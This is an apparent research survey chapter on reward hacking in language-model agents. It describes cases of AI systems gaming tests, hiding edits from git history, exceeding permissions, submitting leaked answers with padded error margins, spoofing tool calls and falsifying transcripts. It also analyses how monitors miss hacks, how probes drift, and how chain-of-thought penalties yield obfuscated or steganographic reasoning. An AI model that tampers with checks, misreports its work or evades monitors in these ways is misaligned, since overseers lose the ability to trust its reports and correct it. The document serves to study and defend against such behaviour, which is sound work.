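An agent that tampers with its tests can also try to hide the tampering. According to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026), Denison and colleagues observed reward tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.137%) in a 2024 experiment, and in seven of those 45 the model tried to hide what it had done. The trials used an artificial series of tasks that offered escalating opportunities to tamper.

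Seven cases are enough to establish that a model can hide its tampering, but too few to tell how often it does. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of hidden tampering would run from about one trial in 11,600 to one in 2,300. As a share of all tampering, it would run from about 6% to 30%. Trials that use similar tasks are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

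Comparing models requires even more cases. Suppose another model went through the same trials and hid its tampering three times. If both models had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur by chance about a third of the time.

The confidence intervals also apply only to trials like these. Ordinary programming tasks offer fewer opportunities to tamper, and other models may behave differently. Ozer and colleagues use the 0.137% figure only as a rough check on their simulation of security incidents and note that the two settings are not equivalent.

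### Omission, false description and altered records

An agent can hide a change by not mentioning it, describing it falsely or altering the record of it. Suppose an agent's median function returns 2 where the specification requires 2.5, and the agent changes the test to expect 2.

If the agent's final report describes the new function but doesn't mention the edited test, a developer can detect the omission by comparing the report with a list of changed files. It is harder to tell whether the omission was deliberate. In Ghosh's experiment, agents that never mentioned a special case in their ordinary reports admitted it when Ghosh asked for a report on their work, so an agent may leave out a change only because nobody asked.

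If an agent edits a test file and then reports that the file is unchanged, the report is false. A developer can show this only if the report makes a claim specific enough to be wrong and a record contradicts it. The agent may still have made a mistake, since models lose track of earlier steps in long sessions. The evidence that it lied deliberately is stronger if its reasoning mentions the edit just before it denies making one.

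The agent can also alter the record of its changes. Programmers usually track changes with git, which stores successive versions of a project's files. If the agent rewrites this history so that the test appears to have expected 2 from the start, a developer can't detect the change without an earlier copy of the history or a log of the commands that rewrote it.

A tidy change history doesn't prove that a model meant to hide its changes, because programmers routinely tidy their histories. They combine small saves into one entry before sharing their work, remove temporary debugging code and exclude automatically generated files. A model that has learned from their work may do the same.

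A tidy history is weaker evidence of a hack if honest agents often produce one too. In the earlier example, 60 of the 80 edited tests were repairs and 20 were hacks. If agents tidied the history after half of the repairs and half of the hacks, 10 of the 40 tidied cases would be hacks, the same 25% as before. If they tidied it after 15 repairs and 15 hacks, the share would rise to 50%. Better evidence of intent would be a step whose only purpose is to hide a forbidden edit, or reasoning in which the agent gives concealment as its aim.

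### Cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), earlier versions of the model sometimes took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Anthropic's automatic monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent.

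Both figures are shares of all activity, including much work in which the model had nothing to hide. They therefore can't be compared with the seven in 45 from Denison's experiment, which is the share of tampering that the model tried to hide. Anthropic also warns that the rate may be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version, which is encouraging. But to rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, a developer would have to find no cover-ups in about three million transcripts, using a monitor that never misses one.

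Such behaviour is also hard to catch before a model goes into use because it is rare. If it occurs in 0.001% of interactions, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing even one case. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the first version widely as an agent, but the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only during monitored use.

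In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took further steps to keep those edits out of the git history. In what appears to be a fuller account of the same episode, Anthropic says the model made its workaround disable itself after use and wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic calls this explanation technically plausible, and a reviewer who saw only the comment might have accepted it.

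The model had described its method as "sneaky", which counts against the innocent explanation. Anthropic then looked for further evidence in the model's internal activity. Researchers have linked some patterns of this activity, called features, to particular concepts, and features linked to strategic manipulation were active while the model was cleaning up. An activation verbalizer, which translates the activity into short pieces of text, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" during the same step.

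In another case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer, and the model did not disclose this. Anthropic gives two accounts of what seems to be this episode. In one, the model tried to solve the problem independently and reasoned that its answer should not be too accurate. In the other, it submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion.

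The model's written reasoning already revealed the concealment, since it showed the model looking for a margin that was "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal measurements instead helped establish whether the model had found the answer deliberately. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that it found the answer by accident. Features linked to cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

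Anthropic concludes that these early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive. The measurements support this, but two transcripts are limited evidence. We can't tell from them how often the same features are active when a programmer asks for an innocent clean-up, and some features may respond to the subject of a text rather than to deception. A feature linked to malware might be active whenever a model works on security code, whatever the code's purpose.

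### Other omissions and false descriptions

Anthropic also found a model leaving a change out of its report during training. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then correctly reported that all five target tests passed, but did not mention the deletion. Comparing lists of the files before and after the task would reveal it.

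In a second training case, the instructions ruled out macros, which are small programs that automate steps in an application. The model used macros anyway. It also added a variable to its script that had no function except to indicate, through its name, that no macros were used. Anthropic interpreted this as an apparent attempt to fool automatic checks, though the script itself shows that the model used macros.

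The verbalizer produced text about a grader in both cases, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned one. When the model deleted the test file, the text included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". Anthropic did not test whether this internal activity affected what the model did.

Early versions also made false claims while working for Anthropic's staff. When asked to find security flaws in a program, they occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as if they had been there all along. Anyone with the original program could refute this. In another session, the model had read-only permission but tried to post a comment online, falsely labelling the command a dry run that would post nothing. When a safeguard blocked the command, the model claimed the attempt had been an accident. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than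 0.0002% of the model's responses.

### A criminological experiment

Ozer and Nti used ideas from criminology to design the experiment in which five of seven models cheated on tasks with a faulty test. One theory is that people break more rules under strain, and another is that a capable guardian deters them. The agents therefore faced either no pressure, repeated failure and criticism, or a threat of shutdown. The researchers also told half of the agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Each model attempted all 20 tasks under each of the six combinations.

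The preregistered plan covered five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 were added later. In the planned analysis, neither pressure nor the auditor had a statistically reliable effect on cheating.

Ozer and Nti designed a further analysis of concealment after reading the transcripts. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, reviewed the reasoning, code and final report from each of the 467 cheating episodes without being told which model had produced them. A finding counted only if both agreed. In 22% of the episodes, the report described code that broke the specification as compliant. In 33%, the code made the special case for the faulty test look like a general rule.

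| Model | Cheating episodes | Report explained the conflict clearly | Report misrepresented the code | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 15% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 14% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 53% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% | 0% |

The last column includes both reports that don't mention the change and reports that are misleading about it. Gemini 3.6 Flash produced 64 of the 101 reports that misrepresented the code. Without it, the overall share would be 11% instead of 22%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

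Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus, but each time it disclosed at least part of what it had done. It also asked the team to correct the faulty test. A developer who measures only cheating would rate the two models the same, although Kimi K3 is far easier to oversee.

Many reports fell between silence and a clear explanation. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a "calibration expectation" in its code without disclosing that the code violated the specification. Ozer and Nti had planned to count disclosures with a keyword search, but the search found only 95 reports, while the two judges found 259 that at least partly disclosed the conflict.

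In 97% of cheating episodes, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, so few of the misleading reports came from agents that had missed the conflict. In 35%, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice the cheating. Such reasoning is limited evidence of concealment, because Kimi K3 considered detection more often than any other model (in 72% of its cheating episodes) and hid nothing.

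The warning about an auditor also had mixed effects. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 episodes without the warning and 26 of 60 with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro considered the possibility of being detected about three times as often with the warning, but cheated almost as often as without it.

These percentages depend on the two judges, who agreed well but not perfectly on what each report disclosed. No human checked this part of the coding, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own episodes along with the others. The providers of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the judges could have missed some cases where these models recognised the conflict.

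### Transcript tampering in the Hugging Face incident

Ozer and Nti's agents could not alter the logs of their own actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some of these agents falsified parts of their records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts from the incident.

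At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR considers this an underestimate because the classifier that produced it applied the criteria narrowly. Looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave figures of around 50%.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, in which the record showed one command while a different one ran. All the spoofed calls METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The steps that set up the spoofing also remained visible in the transcript.

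The 7% is a share of all the transcripts METR examined, including those of agents that never tried to conceal their actions. Ozer and colleagues describe it as the success rate of agents that did try, so their second-hand account of Denison's counts also calls for some caution.

The agents' reasoning is unusually direct evidence of their intent. It shows them trying to convince the automatic scorer that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way, and METR saw no case in which an agent's stated aim was to deceive people. The agents had concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had followed the rules, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

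Some agents deleted log files on the machines they were using. Others correctly concluded these files were not the authoritative record. METR saw no agent succeed in editing its real transcript afterwards, though it could not rule this out. Some agents also tried to make their recent activity disappear from the transcript. METR is relatively confident that none succeeded in the period it studied, because the agents had a long record of failed attempts.

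METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and later found several cases of spoofing that the model had missed. In another case, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that this model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

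### Who can write to the log

Hiding a change can leave more evidence than making it openly, if the agent can't write to every record. When Claude Mythos Preview kept its edits out of the git history, the session transcript still contained the steps it took to hide them. If it had made the edits openly, the records would have contained only the edits, and Anthropic would have had less reason to suspect intent.

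A similar contradiction appears if the agent edits a test file and rewrites the git history to hide the edit, but the developer has stored a hash of the original file elsewhere. The file no longer matches the hash, yet the history contains no edit. An honest repair would normally appear in the history, so this mismatch is stronger evidence of tampering than the changed file alone.

If the agent can write to the only log, it can remove all evidence of the change. Once it has restored the test file and deleted the entries about it, the log may be the same as after honest work. A clumsy attempt may leave a gap in the log, but a developer can't count on that.

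A log that is protected from later edits can still contain false entries. The spoofed tool calls put false information into the log as the agent worked, so nobody had to alter it afterwards. Developers therefore need to know where the entries come from as well as who can change them.

An agent can hide a change without altering the log. It can leave the change out of its report, which can mislead only a reader who relies on the report. It can also disguise a special case as a general rule, and the log can still be accurate.

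The known cases probably make hiding look less effective than it is, because researchers can study only the attempts that left some evidence. Ozer and Nti propose testing this more directly by giving agents a writable log of their own actions and measuring how often the agents edit it. The researchers would also need a copy of the log that the agents could not reach, or they would miss the edits that worked.

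## How penalising detected exploits favours undetected ones

A penalty applies only to the hacks that a monitor flags. Suppose a model sometimes replaces the tests and sometimes special-cases them, and the monitor catches replaced tests more often. Either trick earns full reward when the monitor misses it, so special-casing earns more on average and training makes it more common. This happens even if the model has no information about the monitor and never tries to hide anything.

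### What a hack earns

Let every attempt earn b, let a pass earn R more, and let a flag cost P. If every hack passes and the monitor catches hacks of kind i at the rate d_i, a hack of that kind earns on average

b + R − P·d_i.

An honest attempt that succeeds at the rate s, and that the monitor wrongly flags at the rate f, earns on average

b + sR − fP.

When two kinds of hack differ only in their detection rates, the one with the lower rate earns more reward, so the kinds detected least often tend to displace the others.

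The coding experiment by Wong and colleagues supplies numbers for the formula: b = 0.5 and R = P = 3. The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking took off. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time about hacks and honest answers alike, the averages are

hack: 0.5 + 3 − 3 × 0.9 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Wong and colleagues give these two totals but no general formula, so the formula was reconstructed from their reward settings. They describe the false flags as falling on correct attempts, which would make the honest total about 1.45, whereas 1.25 follows if the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of all honest attempts.

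A hack pays better than honesty when

d_i < f + (1 − s)R/P.

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.65 = 0.75, so any kind of hack that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time gets a higher average reward than an honest attempt. This can happen even when the overall detection rate is high. If a monitor catches 90% of all hacks but only 60% of one kind, that kind gets an average reward of 1.7.

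### How often the model tries each hack

Training can only reinforce hacks that the model tries, so the kind with the lowest detection rate is not always the kind that training reinforces most. Suppose the monitor misses 40% of one kind of hack and 20% of another, but the model tries the first in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the second in 10. On average, the second goes undetected twice per 1,000 answers and the first only 0.4 times, so training has five times as many chances to reinforce the second.

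*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) tested this with small language models as judges. In 5 of its 12 main training runs, the exploit that became dominant was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the model tried most often. A measure combining the two rates predicted the dominant exploit better. In six further runs, the researchers planted two exploits at rates of 3% to 3.8%, and in all six the combined measure correctly predicted which would dominate and roughly when its use would rise sharply.

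Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a successful exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones. A hack's advantage is largest when honest successes are rare, as with the single trick in a group of 16 answers.

### Ten runs of each experiment

Wong and colleagues' model wrote no chain of thought, so their penalties applied only to its answers. They ran every setup ten times, each with the training data in a different order. Besides the coding and medical tasks, they had the model write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward for a biography depended on its quality, the number of checkable facts and the share of those facts that a Wikipedia entry supported. They gave the number of facts double weight, which created an incentive to invent them.

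In the coding task, the researchers counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers. They also counted runs in which correct answers fell below half their original rate, because they considered this a way of avoiding the monitor. Under the standard penalty, most runs still hacked, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model judge. The models trained against the judge ended up slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained against the probe slightly worse. Both groups were much worse at programming than a model trained without the loophole.

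Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors to separate the number of a monitor's errors from their pattern. They randomly flipped some of the true labels of hacks and honest answers, which gave accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The table gives the formula's results for these monitors and the two realistic ones, using a solve rate of 35% and the rates that Wong and colleagues measured before the monitored training.

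| Monitor | Detection rate | False positive rate | A hack earns | An honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Language model judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, middle setting | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Hacking earns more reward than honesty under both realistic monitors, though only slightly more under the judge. A monitor with random errors would need to be at least 82.5% accurate for honesty to earn as much reward as hacking.

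### A poor prediction for the 70% monitor

The formula predicts that models will hack against the 70% monitor. The evidence is mixed, and some of it contradicts the prediction.

In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda published *Steering RL Training*, a smaller version of the coding experiment with three runs of 200 steps for each setup. Only one run with a penalty ended with hacks in more than 20% of answers. That run appears to have used the 90% monitor, since one of that monitor's three runs hacked and the average hacking rate across the three was 15%. If so, none of the 70% monitor's runs ended above 20%, and the formula's prediction for them was wrong.

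The larger study had ten runs per setup. Its simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This comparison is a weak test because hacking occurred in most runs with the realistic monitors. A simulated monitor could match them and still fail to prevent hacking in many runs.

In the run where the model hacked despite the 90% monitor, the average honest attempt earned more than a hack, but training compares answers to the same problem. On a problem the model could not solve, an honest answer earned 0.5 if the monitor did not flag it, while a hack averaged 0.8. A few hacks went undetected around step 50, and by about step 100 roughly a fifth of all answers were hacks.

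The 75% threshold is therefore an average over problems. With this monitor, the threshold for a single problem is 110% minus the model's solve rate on that problem. When the solve rate is zero, even perfect detection is not enough, because a flagged hack still gets a reward of 0.5, while false flags lower the average reward for an honest failure to 0.2. A larger penalty would solve this. *Steering RL Training* proposes a penalty of 4 instead of 3, which would lower the average reward for a hack from 0.8 to −0.1 and for an honest failure from 0.2 to 0.1.

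It is less clear why models trained with the 70% monitor did not learn to hack. Models trained with less accurate monitors also became worse at programming, so frequent random penalties may have slowed all learning, and 200 steps may have been too few to learn to hack. With three runs, the result could also be due to chance.

Payoffs alone don't determine whether a run hacks. Without a monitor, a hack always earns 3.5 and an honest attempt earns less on average, yet 40% of the unmonitored runs on the easiest problems never took up hacking. The formula shows which behaviour training favours, but how far a model shifts towards it depends on what the model happens to try and how long training lasts.

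### Random and patterned errors

If a monitor errs at random, it detects every kind of hack at the same rate, so the model gains nothing by switching to another kind. A realistic monitor misses some kinds more often than others. Suppose a judge catches one kind of hack 95% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the model starts with equal numbers of both. The judge's overall detection rate is 67.5%, about the same as in the table. The first kind earns an average reward of 0.65 and the second earns 2.3, so training favours the second. Once nearly all hacks are of the second kind, the overall detection rate falls to about 40%, even though the judge's detection rate for each kind hasn't changed.

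This is probably why simulated monitors could match or beat realistic ones of the same accuracy. Wong and colleagues conclude that making a monitor robust may matter more than making it more accurate before training.

The language model judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same detection and false positive rates on the coding benchmark. But GLM 5.1, the more capable model, lost less accuracy during training, and the models trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

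A monitor's errors can also be useful if they follow a pattern. One probe in *Steering RL Training* was trained on examples of hacks similar to those that came up during RL training. It was only about 80% accurate during RL training, but the model didn't hack in any of the three runs that used it as a penalty, a better result than with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. The paper suggests that the probe may have responded to the beginnings of hacks as well as to complete ones. Its false alarms would then have discouraged behaviour that leads to hacking, whereas random false alarms also discourage honest work.

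### Judges that had no part in training

Developers might hope to catch the remaining hacks with a second judge that the model has never trained against. Wong and colleagues tested this by giving three other judges the answers from the first three runs in which Qwen3 235B was the monitor. Qwen3 235B's own accuracy had fallen by 43 points during training.

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
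|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 points | 19 to 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33 points | 14 to 51 |
| GLM 5.1 | 30 points | 12 to 48 |

The other judges lost about three quarters as much accuracy as the judge used in training, so most of what got past that judge also got past the others. Two judges that each miss 30% of hacks would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, but these judges' errors were correlated. If two judges miss the same hacks, the second adds nothing. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might avoid the problem. The intervals are wide because there were few runs.

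The researchers also looked for features of hacked answers that correlated with the judge's mistakes. Many of the features linked to lower accuracy concerned how the answer was presented rather than what its code did, even though the judge had been instructed to go by what the code did and not by what the answer claimed. One of these presentation features appeared in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% of hacks with one. Each feature was only weakly linked to the judge's accuracy, and the statistics are approximate because answers from the same run tend to resemble each other.

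### Changes in a model's internal activity

A model can get past a probe in two ways. It can shift toward hacks that the probe already missed at the start of training, which is the selection effect in the formula. Its internal activity can also change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. To measure the second effect, Wong and colleagues ran the same answers through the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores, which ranged from 0 to 1. They call the difference representation drift.

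In the runs with the standard probe penalty, the model first moved to hacks that the probe already missed. Its internal activity shifted later, when hacking was already common, and the average drift was −0.24. The drift was strongest at the layer the probe read and was also clear at a nearby layer. According to Wong and colleagues, earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues had suggested that an ordinary penalty would not be enough to cause this drift.

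Repeatedly reinforcing hacks might cause drift by changing how a model represents hacking in general, even if training hasn't taught the model to avoid the probe in particular. Either way, the probe becomes less reliable.

A more worrying case involved no hacking. In one run, the researchers set the probe to its most sensitive level. It flagged about 60% of answers at first, and every flag was a false alarm. Over 400 steps the flags fell almost to zero, which looked like a success, but the probe's detection rate on a stored set of hacks also fell, from 89% to 48%. The same selection effect had weakened the probe, because honest answers that avoided a false flag earned more reward.

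A probe trained on hacks from this same task was much more effective, but it also caused drift. Wong and colleagues built one from the first three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as monitor, there was no hacking or drift. When they put the training data in new orders, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32. Jiang and colleagues describe the general problem as a feedback loop in which training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect.

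### Stronger penalties

In the formula, raising the penalty lowers the detection rate above which honesty has a higher expected reward than hacking. It also widens the gap in expected reward between hacks that the monitor usually catches and hacks that it usually misses. The table uses the 35% solve rate, a 10% false positive rate, and the two kinds of hack from the earlier example.

| Penalty | Detection rate needed for honesty to pay as well | Extra reward for a hack caught 40% of the time over one caught 95% of the time |
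|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 140% (impossible) | 0.83 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.65 |
| 6 | 42.5% | 3.30 |

Wong and colleagues measured the size of the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Larger penalties went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) and, more weakly, with more drift against probes (−0.24). Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. In those runs the model did not need to avoid the monitor, because hacking still earned a high reward after the penalties.

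Very strong penalties can also make honest attempts score worse than not trying. An empty program that compiles earns 0.5 and attracts few flags, so the model does better by submitting one if honest attempts lose more to false flags than they gain from correct answers. When the model solves 20% of problems, as it did on the training problems at the start, a penalty of 6 reaches that point with a false positive rate of just 10%. The researchers tried a penalty that rose with the probe's score instead of applying only above a threshold. When they doubled its weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Such collapses were otherwise rare, with 12 in all 670 runs of the study.

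### Screening

Screening does not lower any rewards, so an answer gains nothing by being just good enough to escape a penalty. Screening with probes eliminated representation drift, but the selection effect remained because hacks the probe missed stayed in training with their full reward. Models therefore still hacked in some runs. Screening with language model judges brought no benefit.

Screening can fail even when the monitor makes no mistakes. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every hack, but 4 of 10 runs still ended in hacking. Some correct answers replaced the tests but did not count as hacks, so they stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced replacing tests. As with Jiang and colleagues' labels, counting only successful exploits left out much of the behaviour that led to them.

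*Steering RL Training* compared screening with penalties at the same accuracy. Hacking emerged in four screening runs and one penalty run. But screening did less damage to honest work, and the models trained with it solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. Screening out an honest answer by mistake only removes it from training, while penalising one makes similar honest answers less likely. Screening becomes risky when the monitor removes most of the answers at a step, because the few hacks it misses then make up a large share of what remains.

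### Easier problems

Developers can also reduce hacking by increasing the average reward for honest attempts. At a solve rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%, a monitor has to catch 90% of hacks before honest attempts earn as much reward as hacking. At a solve rate of 49%, the starting rate on Wong and colleagues' easiest problems, the monitor has to catch 61%.

Models hacked less on easier problems, with or without a monitor. When they did hack on these problems, they started about 70 steps later on average than on the hard problems and ended up about 4 points better at programming. Easier problems might only have delayed hacking, so the researchers extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps, but hacking rates barely changed. Developers can't rely on easy problems alone, though, because training has to include tasks the model cannot yet do.

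### Better monitors for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening.

In the medical task, a correct answer received a reward of 1, and agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis received 0.5. Because the reward for this hack is half that for a correct answer, a monitor does not have to catch it as often. If a quarter of honest answers are right, as on the training questions at the start, and the penalty is 1, the judge needs to catch only about 28% of the hacks, but the original judge caught 14%.

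The improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Compared with unmonitored training, the hacking rate was 22.4 points lower with the probe and 23.2 points lower with the judge. The probe lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the judge did not measurably lower it. This is good evidence that training-time oversight can limit a form of manipulation. But at its new setting, the probe caught 75% of the hacks in the benchmark and also flagged 48% of the honest answers. This was tolerable because screening discarded those answers without penalising them.

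In the biography task, the improved judge worked much better than the improved probe. Without a monitor, the model learned to fill its biographies with facts, and the share that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%. The original judge did not reduce this hacking. The improved judge eliminated it, cutting the hacking rate by 86.2 points, and the share of supported facts rose to 32%. The improved probe cut the rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the hacks in its benchmark but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

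These results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers knew about in advance. The researchers also set some monitor thresholds using labelled examples from the task, and a developer facing an unknown hack would not have such examples.

### A model that can both tamper and manipulate

Suppose a model earns the same reward whether its code passes tests or a reviewer approves it. The model can tamper by replacing the tests, or manipulate by persuading the reviewer that wrong code is right. As a rough illustration, assume the monitor catches 67% of tampering and 14% of manipulation, the rates for the same judge in the coding and medical benchmarks. If each exploit earns 3.5 and detection subtracts 3, tampering earns about 1.5 on average and manipulation about 3.1.

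The penalty makes both tampering and manipulation less rewarding, but it gives manipulation a lead of 1.6 that it did not have before. Doubling the penalty doubles that lead. If the developer instead improves the monitor until it catches all tampering, the lead grows to about 2.6. An honest attempt earns about 1.45, which is still less than the model would earn by misleading the reviewer.

This assumes that manipulation always succeeds. If the reviewer believes the model less than about 46% of the time, honest work earns more reward on average, and the penalty should push the model toward it. The outcome also depends on whether the model ever tries to manipulate the reviewer during training.

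No published experiment appears to have let a model choose between tampering and manipulation while penalising mostly one of them. The claim that a model would move from tampering to manipulation is therefore an inference from the formula. Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift from one form of manipulation to another. When their veto stopped a booking assistant from making false claims, the assistant began discouraging customers instead.

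In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, the judge's flags changed the reward, which made the judge a rater as well as a monitor, and so something the model could manipulate. The model kept replacing the tests, but the way it presented its answers increasingly made the judge less accurate. The penalty encouraged the model to add some manipulation to its tampering rather than switch from one to the other.

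If different kinds of hacking are linked, training that increases or reduces one kind could do the same to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits. A model trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nothing rewarded it for flattery. A detector trained on one type of task helped suppress exploits on others. If tampering and manipulation share some underlying tendency, penalising tampering could reduce both. The formula would not capture this effect because it treats each kind of hack separately.

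### When penalties produce honest work

Penalties sometimes reduce hacking instead of hiding it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking under automatic checks, researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had already learned to hack from examples, and subtracted a fixed amount from its reward whenever they detected a hack. The model's real success rate recovered and kept improving throughout training. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on the true labels kept hacking near zero, and the models programmed better than one trained without the loophole.

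In both experiments, the researchers had information about which answers were hacks. With perfect detection and a penalty equal to the reward for passing, a hack earns no more than an honest failure, so honest attempts earn more on average as long as the model sometimes succeeds.

An imperfect monitor can have the same effect if it catches each kind of hack the model tries often enough that honest work earns more reward. A high average detection rate is not enough, because training will shift the model toward any kind of hack that is caught too rarely. Detection rates must also stay high enough as the model changes, and false alarms must not penalise honest work so much that hacking earns more. These conditions are easier to meet for tampering, because a hash comparison or a run of the original tests does not become less accurate when the model changes its wording.

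*Countdown-Code* kept hacking near zero without any penalty by removing the hacks from the examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning. This also required knowing which examples were hacks.

Another approach keeps the monitor out of the reward. Ward and Hu (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that neither penalties nor screening stopped their models from learning unintended behaviour when the monitor was imperfect. They added two small sets of neurons to the model. Developers keep the first set and remove the second. Unflagged answers update both sets, but flagged answers update only the second, with double strength. A flag does not lower an answer's reward, so Ward and Hu argue that the model does not learn to hide its misbehaviour. But exploits that the monitor misses still update both sets, so the method works only if the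 flagged examples concentrate most of the behaviour in the second set.

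## What happens when the chain of thought is penalised

Reading the chain of thought helps a monitor most when the action itself is ambiguous, such as when an agent loosens a test of its median function. If the agent has written that its function is still wrong and that a looser test will let it pass, the monitor doesn't have to guess why the agent changed the test. In *Terminal Wrench*, removing the agents' commentary nearly halved the monitor's detection rate.

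Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict what researchers want to know about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

A developer who finds such a statement may want to penalise it. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack, but it can also keep the hack and stop writing about it, which earns more reward for the same reason any undetected hack does. The second option is obfuscated reward hacking, in which the model keeps hacking but the signs a monitor relies on disappear.

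Penalising the chain of thought can remove a model's explanation of its tampering more easily than the evidence in changed files. A model that replaces the tests can often earn the same reward without explaining what it is doing, but not without replacing them. The changed files therefore remain as evidence for as long as the model uses the exploit.

### The 2025 OpenAI finding

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a monitor that reads the chain of thought, both as a way to detect bad behaviour and as a training signal. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, report that Baker's monitors caught frontier models' reward hacks in coding tasks with high reliability. But training against such a monitor could produce reasoning that contained bad behaviour the monitor could not detect, according to Drori and colleagues (2026)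 in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, similarly describe Baker's finding that banning any mention of a particular hack removed the mention, but the hack persisted.

Drori and colleagues report that OpenAI's proposed fix was to train only against monitors with access to the model's output but not its chain of thought.

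### Banned words in reasoning the model needs

When a statement disappears from the reasoning, the model may have moved that step into its internal computation, or it may still be writing the step down in a form the monitor doesn't recognise. Skaf and colleagues tested whether training can produce disguised reasoning of this kind, which they call steganographic. They used harmless tasks that small models solve much better with written reasoning, and set the reward to

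r = r_task − p_CoT,

where r_task rewards a correct answer and p_CoT is a penalty for using certain words or symbols in the chain of thought. The monitor was a simple text search for the banned strings. Nobody told the model to hide anything.

In the first task, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct multiplied two numbers, and the monitor had a list of banned ways to write multiplication. Skaf and colleagues extended the list from one entry to seven and then to about 70, and each time the model settled on an expression that was not on it.

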